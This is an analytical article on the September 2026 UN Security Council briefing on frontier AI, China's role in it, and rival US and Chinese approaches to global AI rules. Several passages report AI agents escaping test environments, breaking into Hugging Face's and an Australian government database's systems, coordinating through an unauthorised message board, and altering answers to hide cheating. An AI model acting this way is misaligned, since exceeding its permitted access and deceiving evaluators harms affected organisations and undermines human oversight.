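# China's absence and the limits of consensus after the 2026 UN Security Council meeting on AI

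## The Security Council meeting of September 2026 and the two arguments that followed

On 23 September 2026 the United Nations Security Council, the 15-member body responsible for international peace and security, met to discuss the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, three companies that develop or distribute AI models, addressed the members, as did the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They warned that AI could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, and they asked governments to agree on common standards. The governments present disagreed about whether to do so.

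Commentators have since made two arguments. The first is that global norms for AI (shared expectations, legally binding or not, of how states or companies should behave) need the participation of China and the other rival states whose companies build the most capable AI. The second is that consensus, in which a text passes without a vote because no participant formally objects, is too slow for a technology that changes this fast. Including these rivals and moving faster are hard to combine, because states that distrust one another rarely agree quickly.

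### What the Council can decide

The Security Council has five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, elects ten more for two-year terms. In 2026 those ten were Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. The presidency passes to a different member each month, and that member often holds a "signature event" on a subject it chooses.

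A resolution on a matter of substance needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto it by voting against it. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. Procedural decisions also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed, so the Council can hold meetings on subjects that a permanent member would rather not discuss.

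The UN Charter obliges all members to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council's strongest powers, which include imposing sanctions and authorising force, are in Chapter VII. To use them, it must first determine under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nobody has worked out in any detail when AI would meet that test. *Aware but Unwired* (2026), a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, lists this among five gaps in the Council's ability to deal with AI, along with its lack of regular access to technical expertise. The Council's founders designed it to deal with identifiable actors and conduct that can be attributed to them, but an AI-enabled attack may involve a private company, software whose workings are hard to observe, and a dispute over who was responsible. The report judges that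 creating a dedicated subsidiary body or a new agenda item on AI would need more agreement among the permanent five than currently exists.

A presidential statement ranks below a resolution, and the president reads it out on the Council's behalf once all fifteen members have agreed to it. A briefing requires less of members than either. Invited speakers inform the members, the members respond, and the meeting can close without a decision. The Center on International Cooperation argues that such meetings still matter because phrases like "meaningful human control", repeated in Council debates, Assembly resolutions and reports of the Secretary-General, may in time become customary international law, which develops from what states do and believe they are obliged to do. This is a plausible but slow way to establish a norm, and it works only if the important states repeat the same phrases.

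### Three earlier meetings

The Council had been hearing about AI since July 2023, when the United Kingdom convened the first formal meeting on the subject. The United Nations' summary of that meeting, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, resembles the 2026 summary in places. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that they could not leave the development of AI solely to private companies, and that no standards or best practices existed for testing AI systems for misuse or safety. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction, and proposed that the Council consider a working group on AI for peace and security. Secretary-General António Guterres said that "never again will technological innovation move as slowly as today," comparing the more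 than fifty years printed books took to become widely available across Europe with the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users.

The United States convened the second meeting on 19 December 2024, according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024). The ministerial briefing was the signature event of the American presidency of the Council that month, and the United Nations programme listed Secretary of State Antony Blinken as chair. South Korea followed on 24 September 2025 with an open debate, in which states outside the Council may also speak. President Lee Jae Myung was to chair, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

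Bengio also briefed the Council at that debate. He said scientists still did not know how to design AI that would reliably follow instructions and not harm people, and he thought AI might surpass humans in most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University, was more concerned about who gets to build AI and asked for smaller models that need less data. The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* records that later speakers discussed killer robots, cyberattacks, disinformation, jobs and what Somalia's president called digital colonialism. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, concluded that the Council should narrow its focus if it meant to continue.

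Members have also discussed AI less formally. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists two "Arria-formula" meetings, which members organise outside the official programme: one in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation, and one in April 2025 on trustworthy AI. On 2 September 2026 the Council held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts.

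The meeting of 23 September 2026 was therefore at least the fourth formal one on AI, though some reports mistakenly call it the second. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, described it as the first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Ana-Maria Stanciuc's live report for The Next Web, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). The miscount may have come from that narrower claim.

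### Why France called the meeting

France held the Council presidency in September 2026 and scheduled the briefing, the Council's 10,228th meeting, for the week when heads of state gather in New York for the General Assembly. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) cites a UN count showing that 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier.

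France argued that the safety testing of AI was a matter for the Security Council because AI makes dual-use expertise, knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, easier to acquire in cyber operations, biology and chemistry. By this reasoning, a sufficiently capable model bears on international security whatever its developer intended.

Events that summer had provided a more immediate reason. In July, OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environments during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions over five days. A UN scientific panel described how the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had been involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a library of shared software. Anthropic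 reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached real outside systems during similar tests. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

The speakers included Altman and Amodei, whose companies' models had accessed other people's computers without authorization, and Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents.

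### What the briefers warned of and asked for

Bengio, who spoke first, co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. He told ambassadors that agents built by leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He warned of catastrophic misuse, the concentration of power, and loss of control over AI systems. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared mechanism for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for the licensing of frontier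 AI.

Bengio was sharper with the executives who would speak after him. AI companies often say they are stuck in a race that none of them can leave on its own, and he rejected that claim. "The race is not a law of nature," he said. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can."

Sam Altman of OpenAI began with human control, saying that companies should not build systems unless they can give strong evidence that they can align them (make them pursue what their makers intend), monitor them and keep them safe. If Bengio was right that the companies have no convincing technical solutions, Altman's test implies that they should be building much less than they are. Altman wanted common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models, fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels through which governments, operators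 of critical infrastructure and technical experts could warn each other of weaknesses. He did not think laboratories in San Francisco should make the most important decisions alone. He also reminded the Council that rival countries that do not much like each other have come together before in the face of a powerful new technology (Reuters, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026).

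Dario Amodei of Anthropic, speaking by video link, began with the benefits of AI, citing his company's discovery of a molecular machine that might be useful in gene therapy. He feared misuse, above all for biological weapons, and AI that accelerates beyond its developers' ability to control it. He proposed three areas for international cooperation. The first was narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. The third was global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.

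Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, who also spoke remotely, drew a different lesson from the break-in at his own company. He said companies should not keep increasingly capable systems entirely to themselves, and suggested requiring them to share full agent traces, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did. He most feared unequal access to powerful AI, which could leave defenders weaker than attackers and put most companies and countries at the mercy of the few that have it. More open-source AI, he argued, would spread the capability more widely. He also warned against science-fiction imagery and language that makes AI sound human, because he thought fear was a poor guide to policy.

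The four did not offer one programme. Delangue's remedy of wider access is in tension with the others' fear of misuse, since attackers could also run a model that is available to everyone. Bengio and the two laboratory chiefs disagreed about whether companies could slow down by themselves. All four did agree that governments and companies need a common way to report dangerous behaviour by AI systems. This is a more modest request than Amodei's verification systems or Bengio's licensing, and it would not stop anyone from building a system.

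### How the members replied

Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and to HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He said that the international community must now regulate AI, as with the atom, to gain its benefits and avoid the worst. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language account, adds that he wanted states to draw up the rules together within the UN framework, with stronger safeguards and a global mechanism for governing AI. He argued that people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks had to keep pace with AI's capabilities.

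British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the executives were warning governments in stark terms not to leave it to them to prevent a disaster, and that "we cannot ignore them because they are right" (quoted in ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). He said governments had to make AI safe, ensure that the companies were transparent and prepare better for accidents, and that AI's large benefits would come only with regulation in place. Britain would take the matter to the G20, the group of large economies, which it leads in 2027.

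Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, made the broadest case for the Council's involvement. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports his argument that any technology affecting war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability falls within the Council's purview, and that members should not wait for a collapse before building collective defences. He warned against regulating AI too heavily or too lightly, but his main concern was delay. "We must not allow the cost of today's hesitation to become tomorrow's catastrophe," he said.

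The other permanent members were less supportive or wanted something different. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any new structure of global governance, while China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Lepkin, said that states should set controls on AI at the national level, and that international dialogue about them had to be intergovernmental and based on consensus. If anyone had tabled a resolution to create a global regulator, American opposition alone would have defeated it, because each permanent member has a veto.

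### What came of it

Nobody appears to have tabled anything at the meeting. Neither Xinhua nor Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, published two days later, mentions a vote, a resolution or an agreed statement. A briefing can produce an agreed text, however. Twelve days earlier the Council had held one on counter-terrorism, 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, at which members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), which carries the UN's news service, says that the talks among the fifteen governments over that statement were reportedly tense, partly because of new language on technology.

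An informal expert group of the Council on technology, peace and security met for the first time on 18 November, and on 24 November the Council met again to consider how AI, drones and disinformation are changing war, as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that day. The report does not link either meeting to the French briefing, and Yi Zeng had already suggested a working group to the Council in July 2023. An informal group can give members the technical advice they lack, but it cannot make binding decisions.

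The more consequential talks may have been at the White House, where President Donald Trump received President Xi Jinping on 24 September with AI on the agenda. The Center on International Cooperation counts a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents among the developments of that period.

### The two arguments

In October, an opinion piece in *The Indian Express* argued that global AI norms need China and the other main rivals, and that decade-long consensus processes cannot keep up with AI. Ajay Kumar's *Business Standard* column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) gives much of the same reasoning for the two claims. It appeared on 1 October, the day before Gandhi's birthday, and takes its title from the Indian principle of non-violence.

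Kumar fears that AI will soon improve itself faster than researchers can understand or control it. A handful of laboratories, mainly in the United States and China, develop the most advanced systems, and he thinks neither country is likely to restrain itself alone, because the other might then pull ahead. He wants India to encourage both to move towards globally accepted principles, but he does not want the two to settle matters between themselves. Because the consequences fall on everyone, he argues, other countries should cooperate on sharing information, technical verification and common safeguards, and insist on a say in the decisions.

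Kumar's main example on speed comes from domestic law rather than diplomacy. The European Union's AI Act assigns systems to risk categories largely by how and where people use them. If a customer-service program acquired the ability to find and correct an organisation's errors on its own, its original category would no longer fit. Kumar proposes assessing capability continuously, with stricter demands as a system crosses set thresholds, and giving regulators delegated authority to act at once. He points to emergency drug authorisation and aviation's airworthiness procedures. The proposal does not apply directly to negotiations among states, because there is no regulator above them to which they could delegate such authority.

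The general argument about participation is that global norms for AI need China, the United States and any other principal rival to take part. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build frontier AI, which could cause harm across borders. If one of those countries stays outside a set of rules, the rules don't cover its systems, and its rival has a reason to reject or abandon the rules for fear of falling behind.

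The argument about pace is that states need a quicker way to agree than consensus. When a text can pass only if no one present objects, any participant can delay it, and talks can last a decade or more, as those on autonomous weapons have since 2014. Frontier AI changes substantially within months, so rules reached this way would come after the harm or describe systems that developers had long since replaced.

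## In what sense China was absent

People who call China absent from the September meeting could mean that no Chinese official took part, that China sent nobody senior, that no Chinese company spoke, or that China promised no restraint. Each claim has to be checked separately, because a state can send a minister and promise nothing, or skip a meeting and still restrain its developers. The United States is a useful comparison because it attended and few people would call it absent.

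### What China's ambassador said

Fu Cong, China's ambassador, spoke at the meeting, so a Chinese official did take part. In the fullest account of his statement, Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he says more about who should have AI than about how to control it.

Fu argued that every country has the right to choose AI technologies, products and services based on its own needs and the market. He objected to exclusive "small circles" in technology and to pressure on countries to pick a side. He said these slow technical progress everywhere and particularly harm small and medium-sized countries. They also make the world less safe, he argued, because they split technical standards and leave systems unable to work together. Chinese officials often use such language about American export controls on advanced chips. Fu named no country, but ABC News quotes him warning of a "petty us-vs.-them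 clique" in technology and of major powers that seek "digital hegemony".

Xinhua's account includes the complaint about small circles but leaves out "digital hegemony". President Xi Jinping landed in Washington the same afternoon to begin a state visit, according to CRI's *중국 대표 "AI의 더 나은 방향·더 선한 방향으로의 발전 촉구"* (2026), a Korean-language page from Chinese state radio. Xinhua, a state news agency, may have preferred a milder version that day, but this is a guess. The phrase may have been left out because the summary is only a few paragraphs long.

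As a remedy, Fu asked countries to exchange more and to encourage open source. In AI, this often means open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or change them. Several leading Chinese companies release their models this way, which gives poorer countries access to AI that they could not build themselves. Open release is also hard to reconcile with restraint, because a developer cannot take back parameters it has published.

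Fu did discuss the dangers of AI. He asked states to keep improving their regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address risks both from AI itself and from its use. He wanted firm action against terrorists, extremists and transnational criminal groups that misuse AI. On military AI, he asked states to act prudently, avoid miscalculation and arms races, oppose attacks on civilians, and leave the final decision to humans. The News International also reports that China wanted technology companies to submit to public regulation and oversight, but it does not quote Fu on this, and Xinhua's account of his remarks on regulation does not mention companies.

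In the rest of the statement, Fu called AI the common wealth of humanity and said it should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, with a larger say for developing countries, and hoped that a global framework with broad consensus would be created soon. He also invited more countries to join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China set up in Shanghai.

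Fu has spoken on the subject often enough that it would be hard to accuse China of simply not attending. At the end of July he said that China would consult other countries through the UN on the major questions of AI governance, as China Daily (2026) reported. On 24 November, at the Council's debate on technology and conflict, he asked states to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and putting up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

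### The rank of China's speaker

China sent a less senior speaker than some other members. France and Britain each sent a foreign minister, the United States sent the White House science adviser, and China sent its ambassador. Russia's speaker, a deputy ambassador, was the lowest-ranking of the permanent five.

These gaps in rank mean less than they seem to. France hosted the meeting, so it had an obvious reason to send its foreign minister. Kratsios, the American speaker, is an assistant to the president and not a cabinet secretary, so if absence means sending no minister, the United States was absent too. Britain is the better comparison because it sent its foreign secretary to a meeting that another country organised.

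China's 2026 delegation was less senior than its 2025 delegation and level with its 2024 one. Fu also spoke for China at the Council's AI meeting in December 2024. For that meeting, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024) lists a diplomat from France's UN mission, not a minister, in the French seat. In September 2025 China sent Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

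Xi's state visit to Washington, which began on the day of the meeting, may explain why China sent a lower-ranking speaker. Senior Chinese diplomats had good reason to be there instead of in New York. The two presidents were due to discuss AI the next day, so it is hard to read the choice of speaker as a loss of interest in the subject. Beijing may have preferred to deal with Washington directly. An ambassador also speaks on his government's instructions, so his rank affects how much attention a statement gets more than how fully the government backs it.

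### The companies that did not speak

The claim that China was absent is much stronger for companies. *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Reuters report from 22 September, the day before the meeting, that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer based in Hangzhou, was expected to address the Council. Reuters cited two people familiar with the plans. One of them said that several other Chinese AI companies had also been invited, including Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. This person did not expect DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to attend, and warned that the plans could still change at the last minute. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not reply to Reuters' questions.

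红星新闻's *联合国安理会将讨论AI安全问题，中美AI巨头公司受邀出席* (2026) reported on the day of the meeting that Chinese companies would receive invitations to speak, though the arrangements were not final. The state-run Global Times was enthusiastic. *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the economist Liu Gang, who thought the invitations might reflect a wider recognition that meaningful AI governance requires all the major technology players. Indian commentators made a very similar argument in October. Zhang also interviewed the researcher Chen Jing, who suggested that the UN could host shared systems for reporting software vulnerabilities and detecting deepfakes, with technical help from both China and Western countries.

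On the same day, however, Reuters no longer listed any Chinese company. Its report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*, names Altman, Amodei, Delangue and Bengio as the briefers and does not explain the change. 尚 and 谭 give the same four names in their account of the meeting itself. Apparently neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot spoke, and neither account mentions a written statement from them.

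The reason is unknown. The companies may have declined, the Chinese government may have advised them to stay away, or the organisers may never have completed the arrangements. The Global Times article is slight evidence against Beijing having ruled out the trip well in advance, since a state newspaper would then have had little reason to celebrate it. A late decision against the trip would fit the evidence equally well.

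An episode two months earlier makes Chinese caution more plausible. In July a bipartisan delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, visited Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the first trip of its kind in seven years. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that the delegates met officials, diplomats, think-tank experts and business representatives, but that China's biggest technology companies would not see them. "We were not able to secure many of the meetings we sought," said the commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, who called this "itself a data point". Analysts thought the refusals reflected an increasingly selective approach to AI diplomacy in Beijing. Razdan also notes that the two governments are still pursuing a dialogue on AI safety even though many of the channels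 that once helped them understand each other are narrowing.

But the July refusals are weak evidence about September. The commission reports to Congress on China's military, economic and technological development, and a Chinese company has little to gain from helping it. The Security Council, where China has a veto, was a much less hostile audience. Moonshot may also have had its own reason to stay away. Around the time of the July visit, the United States accused it of improperly using Anthropic's models, which would have made a public session alongside Anthropic's chief executive uncomfortable.

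No Chinese developer gave the Council a first-hand account of its agents, and Fu could not supply one. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their agents reached real systems outside a test, and the heads of both companies came to talk about the risks. Members therefore learned little about whether Chinese agents had behaved in the same way or how Chinese companies test for it. A European diplomat told Reuters before the meeting that the key question was whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day trigger a war. Those algorithms might well come from rival countries, but all three companies that briefed the Council were American.

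The missing companies also left a gap in the debate about slowing AI development. Earlier in September Amodei had asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it, according to Stanciuc. American laboratories often cite competition as a reason not to slow down alone, so whether DeepSeek or Moonshot would join them matters a great deal, but nobody who could answer for either company addressed the Council.

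### What China and the United States promised

None of the accounts of Fu's statement mentions a limit on Chinese developers. They report no capability level at which a company would have to stop, no licence requirement for building frontier systems, and no offer to let other countries check what Chinese laboratories are doing. He addressed most of his requests to states in general. His call for public oversight of technology companies comes closest to a commitment, but a government can monitor a company closely without slowing its work.

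China had also updated its domestic guidance shortly before the meeting, releasing version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September. According to Zhang, the new version revises the classification of AI risks and recommends technical countermeasures and ways of governing AI. The next day a foreign ministry spokesperson said that China was holding to "the bottom line of security" and improving its laws, policies and ethical rules so that AI stays safe, reliable and controllable. This suggests that Beijing takes the risks seriously, but recommendations to its own developers are not a promise to other states, which would need some way to tell whether China was keeping such a promise.

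Fu's preferred route to a global framework would not produce such a promise soon either. If the framework needs broad consensus, China has no obligations under it until many countries agree on what it should contain.

The United States promised no more at the meeting. Besides opposing new global governance, Kratsios told members that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI's further development. He had been blunter a year earlier. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* records him telling the Council that his government would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies. President Trump had taken the same position at the General Assembly the day before the 2026 meeting. He said that the United States was leading China "by a lot", that he would not stifle AI's growth, and that his government would watch the technology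 closely through the Department of Justice. That last remark was the closest he came to promising oversight, and it set no limit on what American companies may build.

In principle, China favoured international regulation and the United States opposed it, but other members could infer little from this about what either country's developers would do next. China could endorse global rules with little risk while American opposition made it unlikely that anyone would ask China to follow them. Beijing might accept real limits if Washington did, but the meeting did not test this. The one concrete measure the two were then discussing, a system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, was part of their direct talks, not the Council's work.

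China was absent only in the sense that no company building its frontier AI appears to have addressed the Council in September 2026, and the Chinese government, which did address it, offered no limit on what those companies may build. The American government offered no limit on its own companies either. The Council lacked a commitment from either of the two countries whose companies lead the field, and getting China to attend would therefore not have provided one.

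## What the United States, China and other states want from global AI rules

The United States and China both left the September meeting without offering to limit their own developers. The American government would rather have no international rules, while the Chinese government wants states to negotiate them at the UN, where most governments share its view of who should write them. Britain and France want standards that would apply to both American and Chinese companies. Many poorer states want a share in the technology and some protection from whoever controls it.

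### The United States

Kratsios has spoken to the Council about AI two years running. In September 2025 he rejected centralised control by international bodies and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations that he thought endangered progress, according to the United Nations summary. In 2026 he was slightly more open to dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which implies that dialogue short of governance is acceptable. President Trump had been blunter the day before. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that he told the Assembly his country was wholly opposed to any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI.

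In February 2026, between his two Council appearances, Kratsios explained his reasons in a speech in New Delhi, which the White House published as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every country, maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thinks the world abandoned for decades when it could have been a foundation for abundance. He argued that officials use safety as an excuse to centralise control, which makes tyranny more likely. He also said that a focus on speculative risks entrenches the leading companies and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. In his view, AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. Within the United States, he prefers rules specific to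 each sector and use.

The point about entrenched companies has some merit, since a large developer can absorb the cost of licences and audits more easily than a small one. The warning about tyranny applies much more to a world regulator than to the shared incident reports that Altman and Bengio asked for, which would give nobody power over a company's decisions. The case for local rules is weakest for frontier AI. A country can decide how its schools or hospitals use a chatbot, but Australia could not have kept an OpenAI agent out of its health statistics by regulating Australian companies. Kratsios gave the Delhi speech before that summer's incidents, and he took the same position in New York after them.

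The American government offers other countries its technology instead of common rules. Kratsios told the Delhi audience that "real AI sovereignty" means owning and using the best systems available, and that no country can realistically build every part itself. The American AI Exports Program sells partners the "stack" of chips, data centres, models and software that work together. He announced four additions to the program: export financing through American agencies and a new World Bank fund, a scheme to bring partners' own companies into the stack, an initiative on standards for AI agents, and a branch of the Peace Corps to help developing countries use AI in public services. By his count, a billion people already use the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States.

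Critics see self-interest in this as well as generosity. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS after the 2025 debate, argues that the administration wants to set standards in practice by spreading American technology. It cites a July 2025 executive order whose stated aim is the worldwide adoption of American technologies, standards and governance models. In its AI Action Plan, from the same month, the administration also complains that international bodies promote "burdensome regulations" and are open to Chinese influence. Kratsios denied in Delhi that the United States meant to impose global standards or lock customers in. But a government that has built its public services on American chips and models would find it expensive to switch, whatever the seller intended. If enough governments build their services this way, Washington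 will have much of a rule-maker's influence without negotiating any rules.

The US rejection of international bodies is also quite new, and it has limits. According to CSIS, the first Trump administration endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2019, and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. Under President Biden, the United States joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety and led a General Assembly resolution on AI. In 2025, Washington declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit and then, at the Council, opposed global governance outright. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said that the government was still talking with allies about coordinating responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).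 He saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues. So Washington objects mainly to institutions and general frameworks, and it could accept a narrow arrangement on a specific danger.

### The White House Accord

Six days after the Council meeting, the administration produced safety commitments of its own. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump had ordered federal agencies to use for AI that same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

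- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and keeping models from breaking into outside systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

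The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to settle standards and best practices. The text creates no new legal duty but leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called the text morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in the Axios report *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

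The accord gives the companies part of what Altman and Amodei had asked the Council for, common standards and outside evaluation, but only inside one country. Mascellino mentions no penalty for a company that fails an audit and no role for foreign governments. No Chinese company signed. To find out whether an American model was safe, a government in Nairobi or Beijing would still have to trust the company or an auditor the company had hired.

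### China

Chinese officials have argued for several years that states should make AI rules at the UN. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative combined respect for national sovereignty with the idea of AI as a public good developed under the UN. Three days after the American AI Action Plan appeared in July 2025, China published its own, which CSIS describes as treating the UN as the main forum and tying rules to "bridging the digital divide". At the Council that September, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu attacked "high fences around a small yard", an allusion to American export controls, and asked states to agree on norms and standards by consensus.

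In June 2026, the Chinese government made AI part of a wider programme in a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*. Officials presented it at a press conference on 17 June, where they also said they were speeding up work on WAICO (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described WAICO as a response to requests from the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, for help in closing the gap in digital technology and AI.

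China's position serves its national interest. CSIS argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as a way to blunt American leadership and gain influence while the United States withdraws, and that rules made by international consensus would dilute American power. That is probably right, but it does not make China's position insincere. China took the same position at Bletchley in 2023 and signed the Paris declaration in 2025, so it has been more consistent than the United States. Consensus also protects China, because no text can pass over its objection. If national sovereignty comes first, an international body will also find it hard to request inspections of Chinese laboratories.

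Like the White House Accord, China's domestic rules, including version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, give other states no means of checking the results. Version 3.0 came out fifteen days before the Accord, and both governments responded to the dangers of AI with domestic measures in the same month.

Open-weight models are the most practical part of China's offer. ABC News calls open source "China's approach to the technology", and Fu recommended it to the Council. A ministry in a poor country can download such a model, adapt it to a local language and keep running it even if relations with China worsen. Releasing models for free wins Chinese companies users they might not win by selling access. It also weakens the argument that the world has to rely on American suppliers.

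### WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at Shanghai's annual AI conference on 26 July 2025. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*, he warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly" and contrasted his proposal with a system that a few Western technology companies dominate. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding treaty on 16 July 2026, according to Stan (2026), *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Secretary-General Guterres attended the ceremony, which lent it some of the UN's standing.

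Eight more states soon joined. Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026). Dominica brought the total to 37 members. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists them and cites a Chinese institute's estimate that they cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China alone accounts for more than a third of the members' combined population.

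WAICO has a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can admit observers and set up working groups. WAICO's work seems much closer to development aid and trade promotion than to regulation. SESEC lists three priorities: building members' capacity to use AI through training and joint research, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role. The founding agreement also mentions reducing risks and promoting safe AI, but none of the three priorities involves testing frontier models, inspecting laboratories or limiting what developers may build.

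The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India have not joined WAICO, and no European Union member has either. Of the fifteen states on the Security Council in 2026, only China, Russia and Pakistan are members. China is the only member whose companies work near the frontier, so even if WAICO adopted limits on frontier AI, they would mainly affect China.

WAICO also bears on the argument about pace. Its founders went from a proposal to a signed treaty in ten days less than a year, but they negotiated without a rival, and the treaty places very little burden on its signatories.

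SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European industry, compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending abroad. It leaves open whether members will have a real say or simply end up using Chinese-led standards. CSIS raises much the same suspicion about the American export programme. Washington restricts sales to China, but it is offering chips, loans and technical help to many of the countries that Beijing is courting. Some commentary therefore overstates the difference between the two countries. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, for instance, contrasts a Chinese path of open source and inclusive development with an American path centred on export controls.

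### Britain and France

Britain wants global AI standards, the idea the United States most clearly rejects. Miliband told the Council that his government would put the control of AI at the heart of the G20's discussions in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards to make its development safe, ABC News reports. A year earlier David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, had told the Council that the only way forward was "resilience", which a country can build by itself. Miliband did not detail what the standards would require or who would enforce them, and the G20 includes the United States, which has just told other countries not to pursue them.

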